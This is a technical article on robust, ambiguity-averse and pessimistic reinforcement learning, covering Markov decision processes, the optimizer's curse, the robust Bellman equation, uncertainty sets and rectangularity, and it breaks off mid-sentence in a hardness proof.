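# Robust, Ambiguity-Averse and Pessimistic Reinforcement Learning

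## Planning with an uncertain model of the environment

Robust, ambiguity-averse and pessimistic reinforcement learning are families of methods for making a sequence of decisions when the decision maker's model of its environment may be wrong. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a program that recommends treatments, learns from data which actions bring the most reward over time. Ordinarily, the agent estimates how the environment responds to each action, or estimates the value of each action directly, and then acts as though the estimate were correct. The cautious methods give up some estimated reward to protect against errors in the estimate. They differ in how much they give up and in whether they assign probabilities to the possible errors.

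### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a decision problem with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. A state might be the position of a self-driving vehicle or the health of a patient, and an action might be a direction of travel or a choice of medication (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). Taking action $a$ in state $s$ brings a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves the process to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. Together, these probabilities form the transition kernel $P$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

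A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may randomize, and it may look back at the whole history, but the simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The value function is the expected return from each starting state:

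$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big],\qquad\text{starting from } s_0=s.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. This bound, called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. It is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Searching through every policy would be hopeless in a problem of any size. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, replaces the search with a condition on each state. The best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies

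$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The expression in brackets is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. A planner that knows $P$ and $r$ can start from any guess for $V$, put it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ about 22 passes cut it tenfold. Choosing the action that maximizes $Q^*(s,a)$ in every state then gives an optimal policy. No other policy, even one that randomizes or remembers the past, does better from any starting state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this result the "fundamental theorem of MDPs".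 Parts of it fail when the kernel is uncertain.

### Where model error comes from

The theorem takes the kernel as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in a survey also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the assumption of precisely known probabilities "often prohibitive in practice". They point to reinforcement learning, where the probabilities are unknown from the start. They also point to formal verification, where engineers check mathematically that a system behaves as it should, but the full model can be too large to build, so they sample from it instead.

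The natural way to estimate transition probabilities is to count. If action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$ on 30 of 100 recorded occasions, the estimated probability is 0.3. Doing this for every state and action gives the nominal model, the single best estimate of the environment. With few observations the estimates are noisy, and small errors in them can cause large errors in value. For example, a machine might earn 1 per step while it runs and nothing once it has broken, and survive each step with probability 0.99. At $\gamma = 0.99$ its true value is $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50. Fifty steps of observation have a 60% chance of showing no breakdown, in which case the counts give a survival probability of exactly 1 and a value of 100. The error of one percentage point doubles the estimated value because it compounds over every later step.

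More data would correct that error, but not the error introduced by an inaccurate simulator. If an engineer trains a walking robot in a physics simulator with the wrong floor friction, even a billion transitions will only produce a precise estimate of the transition kernel for the wrong floor. A similar problem arises when the environment changes. Last year's traffic records may give accurate estimates of last year's travel times but little information about travel times after the city closes a bridge. In both cases, the usual statistical error bars shrink as the dataset grows, but the difference between the environment that produced the data and the one in which the agent will act does not.

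### Why maximizing favors overestimates

Even if estimation errors are centered on the true values, a planner tends to overestimate the value of the option it chooses. It picks the option with the highest estimate, which may be high partly because the option is good and partly because the error happens to be in its favor.

Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased taken alone. The largest of the three nevertheless averages 0.85, so a planner that takes the top option expects 0.85 and gets nothing. The general fact is the inequality

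$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a X_a\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[X_a\right]$$

for any set of random variables $X_a$. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the resulting disappointment its name and showed that it can be substantial. The size depends on how close the competitors are. As Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper's simulated figures, confirmed, the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options move apart.

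An outcome worse than the planner predicted is tolerable if the planner still chose the best action. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes when this happens. If one action is much better than the others relative to the noise, the planner will usually find it. If the actions are nearly equal, choosing the wrong one does little harm. The serious losses occur between these cases, when the gap between actions is about as large as the noise.

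Sequential problems are worse than this suggests, because the Bellman equation takes a maximum in every state and passes the result back to earlier states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example. From a start state, going right ends the episode with reward 0. Going left also gives reward 0 but leads to a second state with many actions, whose rewards have mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so left is the worse choice. With so many actions, though, at least one will probably have a positive average reward in the data. The maximum passes this overestimate back to the start state and makes left look better than right. The same thing happens in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates action values from observed transitions without building a model. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) credits Hado van Hasselt with showing in 2010 that the maximum in Q-learning's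 update rule makes it overestimate action values.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, turned the observation into a bound. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of a plan $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimated value. Let $x^*$ be the plan that is truly best and $\hat x$ the plan with the highest estimate. Then the loss from trusting the estimates satisfies

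$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_{x}\Big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) + \sup_{x}\big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big).$$

The proof uses the fact that the first bracketed sum equals $f(x^*) - \hat f(x)$. Because $\hat x$ has the highest estimate, $\hat f(x) \le \hat f(\hat x)$ for every $x$. The loss is therefore at most $f(x^*) - \hat f(x)$ plus the planner's overestimate of $\hat x$, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate at any $x$.

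The first term is small if at least one good plan has an estimate that is not far too low, whereas the second is small only if no plan has an estimate that is far too high. A single badly overestimated plan can therefore ruin the decision, even though many badly underestimated plans may do no harm.

This worst-case bound is tight, but that only means that some problem attains it. Buckman and colleagues argue that real problems tend to come close because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and any dataset of practical size leaves the value of most policies uncertain. They reason that some bad policies will therefore be overestimated, and one of those will be chosen. This is a plausibility argument, not a theorem, but they can point to the overestimation that researchers have repeatedly found in deep reinforcement learning, usually alongside poor performance.

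Collecting more data also doesn't help if it covers only actions that are already well sampled. Chen and colleagues construct a case with two actions, a good one with mean reward 1 and a bad one with mean reward 0, each observed with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset has one observation of the bad action, and the rest are of the good one. No matter how many observations of the good action the dataset has, the single observation of the bad action exceeds their average about 16% of the time, and the planner then chooses the bad action. This error comes from uneven data, and Chen and colleagues report that when a learner can sample every state and action at will, methods that estimate a model and plan with it achieve the best accuracy possible for their sample size.

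### Two routes

A small example is enough to compare the methods. A driver can take a known route, which gives a reward of 0.6 for certain, or a new route, which gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The new route has succeeded on 7 of 10 recorded attempts. This is an MDP with one state and two actions that ends after one step, so the Bellman equation reduces to comparing two numbers. The nominal planner treats the estimated success probability as exact, so it values the new route at 0.7 and chooses it over the known route, whose value is 0.6.

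In only ten attempts, a route with a true success rate of 50% has about a 17% chance of succeeding at least seven times. A cautious planner may therefore choose a different route.

The new route carries two sorts of uncertainty, risk and ambiguity. Risk is uncertainty about the outcome when the probabilities are known. Even if the driver knew that the route's success probability was exactly 0.7, any one trip could still succeed or fail. The expected return in an MDP handles risk by averaging over outcomes. Ambiguity is uncertainty about whether 0.7 is the right probability. A hundred more recorded trips would remove most of the ambiguity but leave the risk about the same. People often treat the two differently, as Daniel Ellsberg's urns show. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first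 urn whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability of red in the second urn can justify that preference, because at least one of the two colors must have an even chance or better there. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

### Three responses

One response is to average over models. The planner starts with a prior over possible environments, updates it on the data, and maximizes expected return across the resulting posterior distribution. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment as the remedy for the optimizer's curse and describe it as "disciplined skepticism". Averaging treats ambiguity as risk, and how well it corrects the optimism depends on how good the prior is.

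A robust planner defines an uncertainty set of transition kernels it wants to guard against, without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset, pessimism more narrowly means subtracting a penalty from estimated values where the data are thin.

The last two approaches, penalizing uncertainty and planning for the worst case, are closely related. A penalty large enough to cover the estimation error turns an estimate into a lower bound, and Buckman and colleagues' pessimism principle is to choose the policy that "acts optimally in the worst possible world". Both approaches aim to reduce the second term of Buckman and colleagues' bound, the largest overestimate, but they underestimate more as a result.

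### A short history

Robust planning is nearly as old as the computational study of MDPs, which began in the late 1940s and 1950s with problems such as managing inventories. Grand-Clément names a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave as the first on robust MDPs. They let the adversary choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action, and they noticed that their model resembled a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley had introduced stochastic games, the two-player version of MDPs, twenty years earlier. In the 1990s, computer scientists arrived at similar models by giving each transition probability an interval instead of a single number. The field took its present shape in 2005, when Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* gave efficient algorithms for several kinds of uncertainty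 set.

Research turned to fixed datasets around 2020. Researchers had long studied learning from logged data under the name batch reinforcement learning, but Buckman and colleagues cited eleven papers from 2019 and 2020 alone that proposed deep-learning algorithms for it. Researchers in 2005 had taken a set of plausible kernels as given and asked how to plan against it. The offline researchers started instead with a log of past decisions, often made by someone else for another purpose, and standard algorithms that overestimated the value of anything missing from the log.

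## Robust Markov decision processes and the worst-case Bellman equation

A robust MDP keeps the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP but replaces its single transition kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. The planner commits to a policy $\pi$, and an imagined adversary then picks the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ under which that policy does worst. Writing $R(\pi,P)$ for the expected discounted return of $\pi$ under kernel $P$, the planner solves

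$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy. A planner with this objective is averse to ambiguity but neutral toward risk.

In the example of the two routes, suppose the uncertainty set contains every success probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The new route then has a robust value of 0.5, so the planner takes the known route, worth 0.6. If the set ran only from 0.65 to 0.75, the new route's robust value would be 0.65 and the planner would take it instead. The choice of set can therefore change the decision, and a later section covers how to make that choice.

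If the true kernel lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy's true expected return is at least its robust value. Grand-Clément notes that if $\mathcal{P}$ is estimated from data by a procedure that captures the true kernel with probability 95%, this bound holds for the robust policy with probability at least 95%.

### Deriving the robust Bellman equation

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, finding the worst kernel for even one fixed policy can be intractable. Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the set is sa-rectangular, which means that the adversary picks the next-state distribution for each state $s$ and action $a$ independently from a separate set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$.

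Now fix a policy. The adversary faces an MDP of its own, with the same states. Its "action" in a state is a choice of next-state distributions, and its reward is the planner's reward with the sign reversed. The Bellman equation applies to this MDP as to any other, so the robust value of the policy satisfies

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{rob}}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{rob}}(s')\Big].$$

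Each term of the sum over actions involves a different distribution, and the adversary chooses these separately, so it can minimize term by term. The planner is left with a weighted average of fixed numbers, one per action, and does best by putting all the weight on the largest. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

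The worst-case Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in the inner minimum. Grand-Clément proves that, when the sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ are closed, its solution is the best achievable robust value from every starting state. Picking the maximizing action in each state is optimal even among policies that randomize or remember the past, so the fundamental theorem of MDPs still holds for sa-rectangular sets. The order in which the planner and the adversary move doesn't matter either, because the worst distribution for a given state and action doesn't depend on how often the policy takes that action.

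### Robust value iteration

The planner can solve this equation by repeated substitution, as in the ordinary case, because the right-hand side is still a contraction. Suppose two value functions $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. Take the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that is worst for $W$. Under that same distribution, the average of $V$ is at most $d$ higher than the average of $W$, because probabilities sum to 1. The worst case for $V$ can only be lower still, so it exceeds the worst case for $W$ by at most $d$. Swapping $V$ and $W$ gives the same bound in the other direction. Discounting multiplies the difference by $\gamma$, and taking the maximum over actions can't enlarge it. Writing $T$ for the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation,

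$$\|TV-TW\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|V-W\|_\infty .$$

The adversary therefore leaves the convergence rate unchanged and only adds work to each pass. The algorithm, robust value iteration, runs as follows:

1. Start with any guess $V_0$, for instance zero everywhere.
2. For every state and action, find the distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that minimizes the expected value of the next state under the current guess $V_k$.
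3. Add the reward to the discounted minimum, take the maximum over actions, and store the result as $V_{k+1}(s)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state's value changes by more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. The guess is then within $\epsilon$ of the optimal robust value.
5. In each state, choose the action that attained the maximum.

Grand-Clément's bounds show that the resulting policy loses at most $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best robust policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a start from zero, the algorithm stops within 70 passes and its policy loses at most 0.18, on a scale where values can reach 10. Robust policy iteration instead evaluates each successive policy exactly. This requires solving the adversary's entire MDP in every round, so each round takes much more computation.

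### The adversary's problem

Step 2 is the only new step, and how hard it is depends on the shape of $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. A common choice is to include every distribution $p$ within a distance $\rho$ of the nominal distribution $\hat p$. The simplest distance is the L1 distance, which adds the absolute differences between the probabilities. Total variation distance is half of this, so it gives the same sets when $\rho$ is halved.

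Suppose an action leads to one of three states with values 10, 6 and 0, the nominal probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the L1 radius is 0.2. The nominal expected value is

$$0.5\times 10+0.3\times 6+0.2\times 0=6.8 .$$

Moving probability from one state to another changes two entries by the same amount, so a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.1. The worst case moves this 0.1 from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the expected value falls to 5.8. If the action has an immediate reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the full backup is $1+0.9\times5.8=6.22$ instead of the nominal 7.12.

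The general formula for the worst case is

$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V(s')-\frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\max_{s'}V(s')-\min_{s'}V(s')\Big),$$

or the nominal value minus half the radius times the spread of values. It holds as long as the best state has at least $\rho/2$ of probability to give up. With a larger radius, the adversary empties the best state and continues with the next best. Either way it ends at a corner of the uncertainty set, because the expected value is linear in the probabilities. Wang, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions*, proved that the corners are enough to determine the robust values of all policies. For an L1 set, this means a planner can replace infinitely many kernels with a finite list.

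Linear programming duality turns the adversary's search over distributions into a search over a single number, a cap $\alpha$ on the values:

$$\min_{\|p-\hat p\|_1\le\rho}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\max_{\min V\le\alpha\le\max V}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\min\big(V(s'),\alpha\big)-\frac{\rho}{2}\big(\alpha-\min V\big)\Big\}.$$

At radius 0.2 the best cap is 10, which leaves the values unchanged and again gives 5.8. At radius 1.2 the adversary can move 0.6 of probability, which is more than the best state's probability. The best cap is then 6, and the worst-case value is $4.8-3.6=1.2$. The simple penalty formula gives 0.8, which would require a probability of −0.1 on the best state.

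The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(p(s')/\hat p(s')\big)$, measures how far $p$ departs from $\hat p$ in relative terms. Its dual is also a search over one number:

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\rho}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\lambda}-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

When the optimal $\lambda$ is positive, the worst-case distribution is proportional to $\hat p(s')e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$. The adversary reweights every state according to its value, whereas an L1 adversary with a small radius doesn't change the probabilities of states with intermediate values.

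A chi-squared set limits $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2/\hat p(s')$ to at most $\rho$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-case expected value is the nominal expected value minus $\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}$, unless reaching it would require a negative probability. The penalty depends on the standard deviation of the next-state values, while the L1 penalty depends only on the largest and smallest values.

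Wasserstein sets take into account how far apart the states are. Moving probability costs the amount moved times the distance, and the total cost may not exceed $\rho$. For a distance $d$ between states, the dual is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\min_{x}\big[V(x)+\lambda\,d(s',x)\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

Suppose the three states lie on a line in order of value, one unit apart. Moving probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 10 per unit of probability, but it covers two units of distance, so the loss is 5 per unit of probability times distance. Moving it from the middle state to the worst covers one unit, so the loss is 6. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary therefore moves 0.1 of probability from the middle state to the worst and leaves the best state's probability unchanged.

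The table compares the four sets on this example. The Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared radii are just large enough for each set to contain the worst distribution in the L1 set.

| Uncertainty set | Radius | Worst-case probabilities | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 6.80 |
| L1 | 0.2 | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 | 5.80 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.032 | 0.396, 0.306, 0.298 | 5.80 |
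| Chi-squared | 0.07 | 0.389, 0.317, 0.294 | 5.79 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 0.500, 0.200, 0.300 | 6.20 |

The first three sets give nearly the same answer here, but their answers can differ sharply when an event has zero nominal probability. If we add a fourth state with value −100 that never occurred in the data, the L1 adversary moves 0.1 of probability to it from the best state, and the expected value drops to −4.2. Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets give the fourth state no probability at any radius, because both distances are infinite for a distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under $\hat p$. A planner using either of these sets therefore ignores every disaster missing from its nominal model, while a planner using an L1 set guards against all of them, including states that the action could not physically reach.

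A small penalty at each step can also add up to a large one. For the machine in the previous section, the nominal model gave a survival probability of 1 and, at $\gamma=0.99$, a value of 100. An L1 radius of 0.04 lets the adversary lower the survival probability to 0.98, which reduces the value by two thirds, to $1/(1-0.99\times0.98)$, or about 34. The true value was about 50, so the robust estimate is conservative.

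### Robustness as regularization

Subtracting a penalty from an objective to make its solution more stable is what machine-learning researchers call regularization. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the match between worst cases and penalties is general. For a fixed policy $\pi$, write $T^{\pi}_{P,r}V$ for one ordinary Bellman update under kernel $P$ and rewards $r$. The robust value of the policy is the largest function $V$ that satisfies $V\le T^{\pi}_{P,r}V$ for every model in the uncertainty set. The same function is also the largest one that satisfies

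$$V\le T^{\pi}_{\hat P,\hat r}V-\Omega(\pi,V),$$

where $\hat P$ and $\hat r$ are the nominal model and $\Omega$ is a penalty that depends on the uncertainty set. The result covers s-rectangular balls around the nominal model, in any norm. In an s-rectangular set the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may share a budget.

Suppose only the rewards are uncertain, and the uncertainty set is a Euclidean ball, so the adversary may shift the vector of rewards in state $s$ by a vector of length at most $\beta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary can lower the expected reward by at most $\beta\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2$, which is the penalty. The norm is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for one that splits evenly between two. Mixing helps because the adversary has to divide its shift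 between the actions. This penalty depends only on the policy, like the regularizers that many algorithms use to keep learning stable. Derman and colleagues show that such algorithms solve a robust MDP with uncertain rewards and a known transition kernel.

If the kernel is also uncertain, within a Euclidean ball of radius $\kappa$, the same calculation adds $\gamma\kappa\,\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)\|_2\,\|V\|_2$ to the penalty. The penalty then depends on both the policy and the value function, which is why the problem is called "twice regularized". Because the penalty has an explicit formula, planning no longer requires solving a minimization at every update, and Derman and colleagues obtain a planning algorithm with a time complexity similar to that of its non-robust counterpart.

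Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, object that the worst-case "probabilities" in this approach may be negative or fail to add up to 1. In the three-state example, an L1 adversary whose probabilities did not have to add up to 1 could delete 0.2 of probability from the best state. The value would then fall to 4.8 instead of 5.8, and the planner would be guarding against impossible probabilities. They add that the radius must be small, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of states.

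Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is a popular family of regularized methods. It adds to the reward a bonus for the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Researchers had noticed that the resulting policies cope well with disturbances, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, worked out which disturbances the theory covers. For rewards, they prove that the maximum-entropy objective is equivalent to a worst case over all reward functions $\tilde r$ with

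$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\int\exp\big(r(s_t,a')-\tilde r(s_t,a')\big)\,da'\Big]\le\epsilon .$$

The theorem assumes finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability. For a single choice among $k$ actions with $\epsilon=\log k$, the worst-case expected reward is the nominal expected reward minus $(\log k-\mathcal{H}(\pi))$, where $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. This reduction is zero for a uniform policy and $\log k$ for a deterministic one. Since $\log k$ is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward maximizes nominal expected reward plus entropy.

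The result for kernels is weaker. It covers every kernel $\tilde p$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\Big[\sum_t\log\iint\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\,da'\,ds'\Big]\le\epsilon ,$$

where $p$ is the training kernel. The constraint holds on average, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. However, the guarantee requires running the algorithm on a different, pessimistic reward, $\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$, for episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards. If $J$ is the maximum-entropy objective under $\bar r$ and the training kernel, then $T e^{J}$ is a lower bound on the worst-case return, counting the entropy bonus. The budget $\epsilon$ is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a larger entropy bonus buys protection against a larger set.

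Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the effect with a simulated robot that learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. When they added an obstacle at test time, the policy from standard training almost always ran into it. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and often got around it. An entropy bonus is still not a substitute for a robust MDP, because computing $\bar r$ generally takes some knowledge of the kernel, and the training procedure fixes the uncertainty set, so the designer can't choose it to address a particular concern. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on, and that robustness appears only with relatively large entropy bonuses.

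### Distributionally robust MDPs

A planner may have some idea of how likely different kernels are without trusting any exact distribution over them. In a distributionally robust MDP, the kernel is random and the adversary picks its distribution from a set of candidates. This model reduces to a robust MDP under two common assumptions, that the transition probabilities of different states are independent of each other and that the environment draws a fresh kernel at every step without showing it to the planner.

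The return in a distributionally robust MDP depends only on the mean kernel at each step. Similarly, suppose a coin's probability of heads is redrawn before every toss and is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The sequence of tosses is then indistinguishable from that of a fair coin. Grand-Clément proves that if the possible mean kernels form a closed and convex set, the problem is equivalent to an s-rectangular robust MDP with that set as its uncertainty set. It makes no difference whether the adversary must keep the same distribution throughout or may change it at every step.

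The equivalence also lets a planner use several estimates of the kernel at once. Suppose the planner treats $N$ estimates as equally likely and lets the adversary choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\alpha$ of the uniform distribution over them. This distance is between distributions over kernels, whereas the Wasserstein sets above were defined by distance between distributions over next states. With the simplest version of the distance, the equivalent uncertainty set contains every kernel the adversary can obtain by shifting the $N$ estimates by at most $\alpha$ on average and then taking their mean.

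The reduction fails if the environment draws the kernel once and keeps it. Two tosses both land heads with probability 0.25 when the coin's bias is redrawn before each toss, but with probability 0.41 when the bias stays fixed, because the first toss then carries information about the second. A good policy therefore has to learn from its observations, and the problem is intractable in general, even with only two possible kernels whose probabilities are known.

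### How fast the solvers are

For sa-rectangular L1 sets, solving the inner problem takes little more than sorting the states by value. In s-rectangular sets, the actions may share a budget, so the best policy may have to randomize, and each update is a true max-min problem. Early methods solved these problems with commercial optimization software, which was practical only for small instances. Ho and colleagues instead break each update into simpler problems of finding how far a nominal distribution must move before an action's value falls to a given level. For sets based on the L1 norm, the Euclidean norm and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, among others, they report that their methods run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDP planning.

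*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2025) uses the link with stochastic games to build a more general solver. The prototype accepts uncertainty sets given as intervals, L1 or Euclidean balls, or polytopes, and handles objectives such as long-run average reward and undiscounted total reward. It can bound its remaining error at any point in the computation. Because it never builds the underlying game explicitly, it can solve robust MDPs with a million states in under a minute. A million states is enough for many planning problems with a known list of states, but six variables with ten possible values each already produce that many, and a robot that sees through a camera has far too many to list.

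## Rectangularity and computational hardness

The algorithms in the previous section work state by state, which is possible only if the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states. But real uncertainty is often linked across states. If a warehouse robot's simulator has the wrong floor friction, it is wrong in every aisle. A rectangular uncertainty set that covers all plausible friction values also contains kernels in which one aisle is slippery and the next is rough. Planning with only the realistic kernels would be less cautious, but it is usually much harder.

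### What the adversary can see

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over states,

$$\mathcal{P}=\times_{s}\,\mathcal{P}_s,$$

where each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ gives the next-state distributions of all the actions in state $s$. The sa-rectangular sets of the previous section are the special case $\mathcal{P}=\times_{s,a}\,\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. To test for s-rectangularity, take two kernels from the set and build a third by copying the transitions of some states from one and the rest from the other. The set is s-rectangular if the third kernel always belongs to it. The realistic friction models fail this test.

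The difference between the two conditions matters when a policy randomizes. With an sa-rectangular set, the adversary can in effect see which action the policy draws before choosing the worst distribution for that action. With an s-rectangular set, the adversary knows the action probabilities but must fix the distributions for all actions before the draw, and it may be unable to make every action bad at once.

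Grand-Clément illustrates this with an example that has a start state, an absorbing state (one the process never leaves), and a discount factor of 1/2. The first action reaches the absorbing state with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. Otherwise the process stays in the start state. Reaching the absorbing state is worth 1 through the first action and 2 through the second, counting all later rewards. The adversary may choose any $p$ from 0 to 1, so it can disable either action but not both at once.

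A policy that always plays the first action guarantees 0, because the adversary sets $p=0$. A policy that always plays the second also guarantees 0, because the adversary sets $p=1$. Now suppose the policy plays the first action with probability $x$. Its value is a ratio of two linear functions of $p$, so the worst case is at one of the two extremes:

$$\min\left\{\frac{2x}{1+x},\;\frac{4(1-x)}{2-x}\right\}.$$

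The first expression, for $p=1$, increases with $x$, and the second, for $p=0$, decreases. The best guarantee is therefore where they are equal, which requires $x^2+2x-2=0$. The solution is $x=\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73, with a robust value of about 0.85. If the set were sa-rectangular with the same ranges, the adversary could disable both actions at once, and every policy would have a robust value of 0.

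Grand-Clément proves that a closed, convex, s-rectangular set always has a stationary optimal policy, which applies the same rule at every step and looks only at the current state. The policy may have to randomize, but if the uncertainty in a state has $d$ free parameters, it never needs to mix more than $d+1$ actions there. The order of moves also doesn't matter for these sets. In the example, an adversary that chose first would still pick $p=\sqrt3-1$, which makes both actions worth 0.85. Because the solution can be irrational even when all the inputs are simple fractions, a solver may only be able to approximate the optimal policy.

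### When the planner can learn the kernel

Convexity is essential to that result. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads from the start state to a good state, which has reward 1, and the other leads to a bad state, which has reward 0. Both states lead back to the start. The two possible kernels differ only in which action leads to the good state. The set is s-rectangular, because only one state has uncertain transitions, but it isn't convex, because it contains only those two kernels.

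The best stationary policy chooses each action half the time. Rewards arrive on every second step, so it guarantees

$$\frac12\left(\gamma+\gamma^3+\gamma^5+\dots\right)=\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma^2)},$$

which is 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A policy with memory can do much better. It picks its first action at random, sees where that action leads, and from then on always knows how to reach the good state. Only the first reward is uncertain, so it guarantees

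$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right),$$

or 4.29. A planner that knew the kernel from the start would get 4.74.

Convexifying the set adds every mixture of the two kernels, including the one in which both actions lead to the good state half the time. Under that kernel, the choice of action makes no difference and the observed transitions carry no useful information. Every policy earns 2.37, so no policy can guarantee more. This lowers the guarantee of the policy that learns by 45% but leaves that of the stationary policy unchanged, since the worst case for any stationary policy is already at one of the original kernels. If the planner knows that one of the two original kernels is correct, the 45% loss comes from guarding against a model it knows to be wrong.

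The issue doesn't arise for sa-rectangular sets. Even if the set isn't convex, it contains a single kernel that is worst for the optimal stationary policy, and no other policy, including one that learns, does better against that kernel.

### Why general sets are hard

A planner can easily find the best policy for a fixed kernel but not the worst kernel for a fixed policy, even though the expected return depends on the policy and the kernel in similar ways. This is because a policy can choose its action in each state independently, so the set of policies is always rectangular, but the set of kernels may not be.

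Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that shows how hard the adversary's problem can become. It uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that follow the arrows of a directed graph, visit every vertex exactly once and return to the start. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is NP-hard: an algorithm that always did it in polynomial time would also give one for every problem in a huge class, NP, that has resisted such algorithms for decades. The proof turns a graph with $n$ vertices into a robust MDP:

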